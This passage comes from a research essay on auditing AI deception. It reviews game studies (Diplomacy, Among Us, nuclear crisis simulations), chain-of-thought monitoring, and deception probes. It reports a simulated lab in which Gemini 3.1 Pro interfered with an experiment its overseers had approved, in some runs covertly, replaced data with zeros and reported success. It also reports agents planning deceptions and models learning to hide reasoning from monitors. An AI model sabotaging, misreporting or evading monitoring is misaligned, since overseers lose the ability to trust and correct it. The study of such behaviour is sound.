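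In another of Patel's examples, the plan appears in a private message to a teammate. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was playing the evil team, and one minion had a power that worked even after its death. The minion called itself "expendable" and suggested that the Demon accuse it. The Demon, which was falsely claiming a good role that detects evil players, made the accusation. The village executed the minion, and a good player used a power to confirm that it had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player, and the evil team won. In one respect this is better evidence than a note that only its writer sees, because the minion needed the Demon to understand the plan, and the Demon then acted on it.

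Blanco (2026) reports in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* that the benchmark's website has published 538 games with every player's full reasoning. An auditor should therefore be able to find the game with Jules, confirm that the note came before the speech, and read the words that Patel cut from his quotations. The auditor would also need to know which 386 games produced the rankings. Blanco adds that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were almost equally good at playing the evil side and that OpenAI's lead came from playing the good side, so the overall ranking does not show which models lie best.

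### Signals and actions in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. He built a comparison between words and actions into the game. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns.

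Each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action that didn't have to match it. Both came from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number, up to 1,000 for all-out war, but showed the models only the descriptions.

A program can compare signals and actions on this ladder without interpreting any prose. Claude's and GPT-5.2's actions matched their signals 72% to 75% of the time, and Gemini's matched 50% of the time. How often Claude's actions matched its signals depended heavily on how far it escalated.

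| Level of action | Matched the signal | Less aggressive than the signal | More aggressive than the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 200 to 500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Payne concludes that Claude deliberately built trust at low stakes and exploited it later. The pattern fits that conclusion, but part of it may result from how he grouped the turns, which appears to be by the action Claude took. Few signals can be higher than an action near the top of the ladder, so most mismatches there will count as exceeding the signal, whatever Claude intended. The fall in the match rate from 84% to 27% is harder to explain this way.

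The software also caused some mismatches by occasionally replacing a chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only the affected player knew this was an accident. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games (86%). Even if a few games had several, accidents probably explain only a small share of the mismatches among the roughly 658 decisions.

In Payne's most dramatic example, GPT-5.2 signalled 725 and chose 725, but an accident raised its action to 1,000. Payne describes the model as building a reputation for restraint over 18 turns and then exploiting it with this strike, but its signal on that turn matched the action it intended.

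A false signal also might not be able to mislead anyone on the turn it was about. As Payne describes the game, both models make all their choices independently before either action takes effect. If so, an opponent would see the signal too late to respond that turn, although the signal could still affect what the opponent expected later. Payne has published his code and results, so an auditor can check the timing and recalculate the match rates using the actions the models chose.

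### What Payne used the reasoning to show

The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning according to the paper, or 760,000 according to Payne's post *Shall we play a game?* (2026). Either way, that is more than 1,100 words per decision. Payne uses this text to argue that the models deceived each other deliberately, reasoned about what their opponents believed, and assessed their own abilities. His evidence is mostly quotations, with some counts. For example, Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns, Claude in 14% and GPT-5.2 in none.

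The argument that the deception was deliberate depends on the agents' recorded private reasoning, because mismatches between what they said and what they did could have other explanations. GPT-5.2 attributed Claude's mismatches to "poor self-calibration". Payne rejects that explanation, saying GPT-5.2 was projecting its own way of thinking onto an opponent that had a strategy.

He may be right, but the passage in which he says Claude "explicitly acknowledged" the strategy is weak evidence. Claude had signalled 175 and acted at 850. It wrote that it was "escalating significantly above my predicted opponent action", which compares its action with its forecast of the opponent, not with its own signal. The game required models to explain any gap between their forecast and their action, so Claude was probably just meeting that requirement.

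A passage in Payne's post is better evidence. Claude wrote that its opponent probably expected restraint because of its previous responses, and that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation". Payne says Claude had signalled conventional action. In the passage, Claude identifies a false belief and plans to exploit it, but the passage doesn't show that Claude had held back earlier to create that belief.

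The characters that Payne assigned make other passages harder to interpret. He presents a line about keeping rivals guessing through an "unpredictable reputation" as an example of Gemini's approach. But in a footnote he attributes the line to a game between two copies of Claude, and notes that the briefing had described the leader it was playing as unpredictable, so the model may have been acting in character. Before comparing how often each model mentioned unpredictability, an auditor should check how often each one played that leader.

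### Does written reasoning reflect what drives the answer?

Logs can contain different kinds of private text. Payne used software to prompt the models for specific assessments, so they were writing for whoever had set the questions. Many models also produce a chain of thought, which is text they write while working towards an answer, but companies sometimes provide only a summary of it. A summary can omit a crucial sentence or make a muddled passage look like a plan. An auditor should therefore find out what kind of text a log contains before quoting it.

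OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's chain of thought can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than looking only at its actions and outputs. The paper behind that report, *Monitoring Monitorability*, proposes several ways to test how informative chains of thought are. In an intervention test, researchers change something that affects the model's behaviour and check whether the reasoning reveals the influence. Guan, Wang and colleagues, who wrote the paper, warn that chains of thought could become less revealing with different training methods, different data or larger models.

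The difficulty of the task matters too. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot tested whether 11 models would follow hints without acknowledging them in their reasoning. With simple hints, the models did this well above the baseline rate. With hints that required some computation, they stayed close to the baseline, presumably because they had to write out the computation to use the hint.

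If games work the same way, an agent playing a werewolf can say "I'm a villager" without planning it in writing, while a scheme such as inheriting the Demon's role and discrediting the Saint is more likely to appear in the agent's recorded reasoning. This may be less true of the strongest models. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the best player in Patel's tournament, has become much better at working without written reasoning and at controlling what it writes.

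Training can also make recorded reasoning less useful as evidence. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes a model that had to keep track of coin flips while its training penalised long reasoning. The model began using abbreviations that made its reasoning harder to follow. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small training run. After training penalised the model's written reasoning, the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

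Cheng also reports that Gemini models generally have more control over their written reasoning than OpenAI's models do. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that reasoning with no sign of deception is equally strong evidence of honesty for every company's models.

### Why a written plan counts for more than silence

*So Long Sucker*, a study of models playing a game of alliances and betrayal, found 107 cases in which a model's private thoughts contradicted its public statements. In one, a model planned to eliminate another player, Yellow, while telling Yellow that they could both win. But OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS never used the channel for private thoughts in 146 games. If an auditor ranked models by the number of contradictions, GPT-OSS would appear perfectly honest because it left no private thoughts to compare with its public statements.

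A simple calculation shows why finding a plan tells an auditor more than finding none. Suppose the auditor thinks, before reading the private text, that there is a 20% chance a message is deliberately deceptive. Let *h* be the share of deceptive messages for which the model writes down its plan, and *f* the share of other messages that come with something that looks like such a plan. Then

P(deceptive | plan found) = 0.2*h* / (0.2*h* + 0.8*f*)

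P(deceptive | no plan found) = 0.2(1 − *h*) / (0.2(1 − *h*) + 0.8(1 − *f*)).

The table uses an invented value of 1% for *f*.

| Deceptive messages with a written plan (*h*) | Probability of deception if the auditor finds a plan | Probability if the auditor finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 5% |
| 40% | 91% | 13% |
| 10% | 71% | 19% |

If the model writes down only a tenth of its plans to deceive, finding one in its private reasoning still raises the probability of intent from 20% to 71%, while finding none barely changes it. An auditor usually doesn't know what share of its plans a model writes down, and that share can fall when a company changes the model's training.

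A written plan is strong evidence only if *f* is small. That is a reasonable assumption for a specific plan, because an honest player has little reason to describe how it will mislead someone and then send the message that does it. The assumption is less reasonable when the prompt asks for a cunning character, or when a model lists a trick among its options and then rejects it. If *f* were 10% and *h* 40%, finding a plan would raise the probability only to 50%. An auditor should therefore look for a plan that came before the message, describes the false belief and fits what the player then said. The minion's note about Jules fits these criteria well, provided the log confirms that the note came before the message.

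Even if a model writes in a private note that it intends to deceive, it might have sent the same message without writing the note. *Why models task game* tests why models exploit loopholes in their assignments by changing what the models believe. Whether DeepSeek v4 Pro exploited a loophole depended partly on its beliefs about oversight and about the grader's ability. An auditor with only the log of a finished game can't change what the players believed.

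Researchers could also use private reasoning to train deception detectors. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Logs like Patel's could supply some of the deceptive ones, where the agent wrote down a plan to deceive. But if researchers labelled every message without a written plan as honest, they would train the detector to overlook deceptions that models don't plan in writing.

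## Controlled experiments and what they add

A finished record can't show what an agent would have done with different opponents, instructions or positions. In a controlled experiment, researchers set the conditions and vary one to measure its effect. They can take away an agent's messages, change its opponents, or build an agent that breaks promises and see how it fares.

### Does Cicero win by talking?

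Taking away Cicero's language would test the claim by Park and colleagues that deception helped it win game 438141. Wongkamjan and colleagues did something close to this in 180 games in which copies of Cicero played all seven powers. In each game, three randomly chosen powers could send messages and the other four could not. The three talkers all sent the same kind of message, and the researchers ran 60 games with each kind:

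- ordinary messages from Cicero's language model
- only those messages that the researchers' parser could turn into moves
- random messages from old human games, matched for sender, recipient and year

The researchers then estimated how many supply centres each kind of message and each starting power added. Messages about moves added the most, but only 0.2 centres more than random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France added 2.8 centres (2.0 to 3.6) compared with playing Russia, the median power. Cicero played France in game 438141, so some of the success that Park and colleagues credit to deception may have come from the starting position.

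Talking helped Cicero very little in these games. But the listeners were also Ciceros, and Cicero's planner gives conversation very little weight when choosing its own moves. A lie that has no effect on another Cicero might still fool a person. The baseline is also slightly odd because it uses random messages instead of silence. If a nonsensical promise alienates a possible ally, sensible messages will look more useful than they are.

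To test the claim about game 438141 properly, researchers would need to have Cicero play against people and let it talk in only some of the games, chosen at random. Nobody seems to have done this.

### Did the message change the move?

Suppose England suggests that Germany move to Sweden, and Germany does. An ordinary game record can't show whether England persuaded Germany, because Germany may have been going there anyway. In their 24 games with people, Wongkamjan and colleagues could check, because they had a record of what people and Cicero planned before the talks. For a suggested move *a*, the recipient's planned moves *P* and the recipient's final orders *F*, they defined

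Per = 1 if *a* ∈ *F* and *a* ∉ *P*, and 0 otherwise.

A suggestion therefore counts as persuasive only if the recipient adopted a move that wasn't in the original plan. The program that detected persuasive suggestions had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72, so its flags were more reliable than those for broken commitments. The table shows how often suggestions succeeded.

| Sender | Recipient was human | Recipient was Cicero |
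|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

People were about twice as good as Cicero at persuading other people. Both made suggestions in around 8% of their messages, which works out to roughly 560 suggestions from Cicero to people and 180 from people to other people. The difference in persuasiveness is probably too large to be chance, unless a few very persuasive players account for much of it.

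Cicero was also hard to persuade, regardless of who was messaging it. This helps explain why changing its messages made so little difference in the games against itself.

The low success rate with people has at least two possible explanations. Cicero may have made weak arguments, or people may have ignored its suggestions because they suspected that they came from a machine. They had been told that they would face one, and they lied to it more often than to each other. They marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, or about 5.3%, and 45 of their messages to other people, or about 2.0%. Their rate of lying to Cicero was therefore two or three times as high. Wongkamjan and colleagues report 3.7% and 0.6%, a sixfold difference, because they divide both counts by the total number of messages that people sent.

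Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying what players believe about their opponents. This experiment told everyone the same thing, so it can't.

Persuasion alone doesn't show deception, because an honest suggestion can also change someone's orders. But the measures of persuasion and broken promises could be combined. If a message caused the recipient to change plans and contained a promise the sender then broke, that would come close to deception under the effect-based definitions. The logs from these games should contain enough information to count such cases.

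### Agents built to break agreements

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022), Kramár, Eccles and colleagues built Diplomacy agents and controlled how honest they were. The agents agreed on formal contracts for the next turn instead of writing sentences. One set of rules let two agents agree not to attack each other, and the other had them agree on the exact move of every unit.

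When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't. In contrast to Cicero's games against itself, this result shows that communication can make a large difference in Diplomacy if listeners act on it.

The researchers then let some agents break their contracts. A "Simple Deviator" agreed to a contract and then chose its moves as if the contract didn't exist. A "Conditional Deviator" assumed that its partner would keep the contract and looked for the move that best exploited this. Both beat the agents that always kept their contracts, and the Conditional Deviator won two to three times as often as those agents.

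In a retrospective audit, profiting from broken promises is weak evidence that an agent intended to deceive. The Simple Deviator profits because its partners rely on its promises, but it isn't designed to mislead anyone. It just ignores what it agreed to. An auditor who saw this pattern in a game record might well conclude that the agent had planned to deceive its partners.

Kramár and colleagues also tested two defences. "Binary Negotiators" stopped dealing with any agent that broke a contract. "Sanctioning Agents" went further and tried to hurt it for the rest of the game, choosing moves to maximise

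*V*ᵢ − α*V*ⱼ,

where *V*ᵢ is the agent's own estimated chance of winning, *V*ⱼ is the contract-breaker's, and α sets how much the agent cares about punishment. The researchers used α = 1, so hurting the contract-breaker counted as much as helping oneself. When most of the players were Sanctioning Agents, Conditional Deviators won less often than they did.

The researchers tuned one agent, the "Learned Deviator", to do as well as possible against six Sanctioning Agents. It kept its contracts until it expected a large enough gain from breaking one and the other players were too weak to retaliate. It kept 99.7% to 99.8% of its contracts overall. Under the peace contracts, it first broke one on turn 82 on average, in games that averaged 101 turns. It won 53.1% of the games in which it broke a contract, but it might have won many of them anyway, because it had waited for a favourable position.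 Overall, it won only 1.7% more often than the Sanctioning Agents.

An auditor who counted broken promises would rate this agent as almost perfectly honest. A very low rate of broken promises, such as Cicero's, can come from an agent that keeps its word or from one that waits for the right moment to break it. Cicero probably wasn't waiting, because it had no way to store a long-term plan. The auditor should therefore check whether the broken promises cluster at moments when the victim could no longer respond.

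These agents operated in a simpler setting than Cicero did. Their contracts were exact, so a victim could always tell when an agent had broken one, whereas promises in ordinary language are often vague enough to dispute. The honest agents also couldn't learn to stop punishing, even though punishing hurt their own play. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only nearly stable, because its members have some incentive to stop sanctioning or to break contracts themselves.

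### Does winning as an impostor measure deception?

Experiments with language models have mostly used hidden-role games. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) ran 2,054 text-based games of *Among Us* with 18 models. Each game had five crewmates and two impostors. They gave every model a "Deception Elo" based on its wins as an impostor and a second rating based on its wins as a crewmate. Models trained to reason at length did much better than others as impostors but not as crewmates. The researchers concluded that AI progress was improving deception more than detection.

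This assumes that an impostor wins by deceiving people. It can also win by killing efficiently, or by staying alive until time runs out.

Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, measured the players' beliefs directly. Before and after each meeting, the software asked every player how likely each of the others was to be an impostor. For an impostor *i*, the measure of successful deception was

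Δ*S*ᵢ = average over crewmates *j* of [*b*ⱼ(before) − *b*ⱼ(after)],

where *b*ⱼ is the probability that crewmate *j* assigns to *i* being an impostor. If a crewmate's suspicion falls from 40% to 25%, that crewmate contributes +0.15.

The study covered 21 models and more than 8,700 games. When models played against copies of themselves, the average was negative for every model, meaning that crewmates suspected the impostors more after a meeting than before it. In games between different models, ratings based on impostor wins correlated at only 0.22 with this measure and at 0.47 with a measure of survival and progress. Crewmates' ratings correlated at 0.81 with how accurately they identified the impostors.

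So Deception Elo may be a poor measure of deception, but Δ*S* has problems too. Suspicion depends on what everyone says in a meeting, and it might have risen even further if the impostor had told the truth or kept quiet. The software also checked players' claims about where they had been, and could add the words "LIE DETECTED" to the listeners' prompts. Ordinary players don't get this help, and it could easily make a false alibi backfire.

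The same software gave impostors a ready-made alibi and three lies to choose from. It also had a filter that rejected statements likely to give an impostor away. With the filter on, 54.6% of the impostors' statements contained a deceptive alibi, compared with 17.8% with it off. An auditor with only the finished logs might report either figure as the model's rate of lying, although the software's filter had tripled the rate.

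The filter had a different effect on crewmates, who have little reason to lie. It cut the share of their statements that contained invented facts from 26.3% to 7.8%. Many false statements in games without such a filter are therefore probably mistakes, and an auditor who counted them all as lies would wrongly attribute a lot of deception to honest players.

Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, tested the influence of the software more systematically. They built a version of Among Us inside Minecraft, in which eight agents move around a three-dimensional map and can deceive through actions as well as speech. For example, an impostor can pretend to work on a task or follow a victim until nobody else is near. The agents received images along with text about other players' positions. When impostors had only a first-person view, they didn't kill anyone in ten matches.

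In the main test of the software, the researchers ran 192 matches and varied the agents' memory, planning, reflection and instructions but kept the models the same.

| Model playing every role | Crewmates' memory and planning | Impostor wins | Crewmate wins by finishing tasks | Crewmate wins by vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Tracks beliefs, plans one step at a time | 29 of 48 (60%) | 19 | 0 |
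| GPT-4.1-mini | Recalls recent events, plans further ahead | 12 of 48 (25%) | 36 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Tracks beliefs, plans one step at a time | 21 of 48 (44%) | 25 | 2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Recalls recent events, plans further ahead | 25 of 48 (52%) | 18 | 5 |

For GPT-4.1-mini, changing the crewmates' software cut the impostors' win rate by more than half. All 55 of the crewmates' wins with this model came from finishing tasks, so the new setup probably just made them better at that. The impostors hadn't become worse liars, and the crewmates hadn't started catching them. The change for Qwen3.6-27B is small enough to be due to chance. The experiment changed memory and planning together, so it can't show which of them mattered.

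Ahn and colleagues conclude that physical deception contributes more to winning than verbal deception. Killing without witnesses correlated most strongly with winning, at 0.43 across the 192 matches. But impostors win largely by killing, so any behaviour that involves a kill will tend to correlate with winning, whether or not it deceives anyone.

The researchers then compared 12 models in 1,152 matches and examined the three best and three worst impostors in detail. The best three faked tasks 6.6 times as often as the worst three. Across these six models, faking tasks had a correlation of 0.72 with win rate, which is not significant at the 5% level because a sample of six requires about 0.81. In the earlier 192 matches, faking tasks had almost no correlation with winning (−0.07).

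The choice of opponents can also matter. *ai betrayal game* reports 16 games of So Long Sucker, an alliance game, in which four copies of Google's Gemini 3 played one another. None of the copies used a form of manipulation the page calls an "alliance bank". Sixteen games is a small sample, but the result is a reason not to treat a model's rate of deception as fixed.

### Looking inside the model

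Researchers who run an open-weight model themselves can record its activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes text. No game record contains these. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso used them to build deception detectors known as linear probes. At the middle layer of Microsoft's Phi-4, the activations form a list *h* of 5,120 numbers, and the probe turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

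score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*).

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ is the function that squeezes the result into that range.

The researchers trained one probe on honest and dishonest examples from outside Among Us, then tested it on the game. They report an AUROC of 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would give 0.5.

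Those figures are less impressive than they look. GPT-4o-mini assigned the deception labels knowing each player's role, and Golechha and Garriga-Alonso say the labels were "very correlated" with being an impostor. An impostor's instructions also state its role, so the probe may have detected the impostor role rather than deception. They acknowledge this possibility and also found that the probe sometimes reacted to harmless uses of words like "suspicion".

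The researchers then tested whether they could change the behaviour as well as detect it. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into more interpretable features, they found one feature associated with promoting honesty that separated impostors from crewmates with an AUROC of 0.967. But when they used such features to steer Meta's Llama 3.3 towards honesty, small adjustments had no effect and large ones made it produce nonsense. Evidently, a feature can correlate with deception without giving researchers a way to control it.

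*Telling FIBS* includes a much better test of whether a probe detects lying. The researchers compared two versions of a model that had learned different hidden goals. Both versions denied having a particular goal, but only one was telling the truth. The researchers removed the written reasoning, which left transcripts with the same structure. Their probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. Nobody could do this from the text, because both versions gave the same answer. The researchers could label the denials as true or false only because they knew how each version had been trained.

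An outside auditor usually can't get activations from the models that played the game, particularly when those models are closed. *AgentDecept* (2026) offers a partial workaround. It took records of Gemini models using software tools, fed them through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied probes to that model's activations. An auditor could do the same with a published game. The probe for false statements reached an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the deceptive records at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%.

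The activations in that test come from the model reading the record, not the model that wrote it. They may show that a passage reads like a lie, as a careful human reader might notice. But they can't show what Gemini believed, and they couldn't distinguish the two identical denials in *Telling FIBS*.

### Choosing between records and experiments

| | Finished game records | Controlled experiments |
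|---|---|---|
| Cause | Can show that an agent deceived and won, but not that it won because it deceived | Can measure the effect of one change, such as replacing Cicero's messages |
| Intent | Available only if someone logged plans or reasoning during the game | Researchers can log plans, or train in a goal so that they know when a denial is false |
| Rates | Describe the games that took place, if few messages are missing | Describe the chosen setup, and can change a great deal with the software |
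| Realism | Can be high, as in Cicero's league games, where opponents didn't know about the agent | Often lower, because people know they are in a study and models may suspect a test |
| Replication | Others can recount the same games but not replay them | Others can rerun the games while the code and models remain available |
| Cost | Mostly the time needed to read | About $2,000 for 2,054 games between models, but at least $4,830 to pay the players in 24 games with people |

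(The last figure assumes the minimum payment of $70 for each of the 69 human seats.)

Record audits and controlled experiments work best together. An auditor might notice in a record that an agent tends to reassure players just before attacking them. An experiment could then repeat the position many times, with and without a planned attack. Starting from the record also makes the experiment more likely to test something agents really do. Otherwise, the researchers' choice of scenario can determine much of the result.

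Controlled experiments on Cicero are still possible because its code is public and researchers can request the trained models. Experiments on commercial language models can become impossible sooner, because a company can withdraw a model and leave only the records.

### When a model suspects a test

An agent like Cicero has no notion of being studied, but language models sometimes write that they may be in an evaluation. It isn't obvious which way this biases the results, because a model that suspects a test might behave better than usual or might act out the story the scenario seems to call for. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) provides a rare example with numbers. Each of 12 models worked as a research agent in a simulated AI laboratory, where its project leader had overruled its objections to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with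 the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run, it replaced the data the experiment needed with zeros and then reported that everything had gone well.

In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote that it might be in an evaluation, more often than any other model did. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. The difference is far too small to show that suspicion made it behave worse. It can't rule out an effect either, because a model can suspect a test without saying so. Researchers could learn more by making some versions of the scenario look more artificial than others.

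Games avoid part of this problem. A model playing Among Us is told that it is in a game, so the experiment doesn't depend on the model mistaking a test for a real situation. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso still worry that a future model might play less deceptively to avoid being studied. The bigger difficulty is that behaviour in an openly declared game may be weak evidence of behaviour elsewhere.

### Does deception in a game carry over?

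One view is that a model's lies as an impostor are weak evidence of a tendency to deceive, because the model is doing what it was told. An actor who plays a swindler convincingly hasn't shown any tendency to swindle. On this view, the games measure how well a model can deceive, and perhaps how readily it accepts a deceptive role. Ahn and colleagues take a similar position on their own results, which they call "game-bounded", and add that faking a task may simply be good play.

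Golechha and Garriga-Alonso accept that their game requires deception but think it is a reasonable stand-in for situations in which deception would help an agent reach its goals. The game does seem to be a reasonable test of whether a model can deceive, since a model that can keep up a false story through three rounds of questions can presumably do so elsewhere. That doesn't mean it would choose to, especially when its instructions call for honesty.

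The argument about roles works less well for Cicero, because Meta had said that its agent would be largely honest. The rules of the game would not excuse a failure to produce the behaviour the developers said they had designed. Cicero can only play Diplomacy, so it could not deceive people in other settings. If its design failed to make it honest, the lesson is about developers' methods and assurances, which could matter for very different systems.

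The best evidence about transfer would come from testing the same models in and out of games. Two models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, played impostors in Mirakhor's Among Us games and also appeared in the simulations by Lynch and colleagues. In the simulated laboratory, neither model secretly sabotaged the experiment in any of its 20 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 interfered without permission in 11 runs and GPT-5.4 in five, but they told the team what they had done.

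This is weak evidence that playing an impostor doesn't make a model covertly dishonest at work. Secret sabotage occurred in none of the 20 runs, but its true rate could still be as high as 16%. The two settings also differ in almost every respect, including the instructions, the stakes and who would be deceived. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates, because they developed the scenario by repeatedly trying it on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro.

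The results for detectors are somewhat more encouraging. *Telling FIBS* trained probes on 28 families of examples, including deception games, and then used them to identify agents secretly pursuing a second task on a computer. The probes' AUROC was 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read only the agents' actions. But no family supplied more than 8,000 of the 163,016 training examples, so the games may have contributed little to this result. The agents had also been instructed to carry out the hidden task, so the test shows that a detector can work in a new setting but doesn't show that a model's tendency to deceive carries over.

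Success against other models may not even carry over to people playing the same game. In a follow-up to the So Long Sucker experiments, *Research · 698 Games · 605 Humans* reports that people won 88.4% of 605 completed games against AI players. Only about one in ten of the games people opened were finished. It argues that losing wasn't why people quit, since the human had been eliminated in only 0.7% of the abandoned games. But players can see defeat coming well before they are eliminated, so the true human win rate could be lower. The models may also have lost through poor play rather than poor deception.

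A proper test of whether a model's behaviour in games carries over to other settings would give the same model the same incentive to break its promises in both. For example, it could negotiate over identical resources with identical payoffs, once in a board game and once as a purchasing agent for a company. In each setting, researchers would run some trials with instructions that required honesty and some without. If the model broke its promises in the game but kept them as a purchasing agent, its behaviour in the game would be a poor guide to its behaviour at work. If it broke them in both, even when told to be honest, it would be much harder to argue that it was only playing a role.
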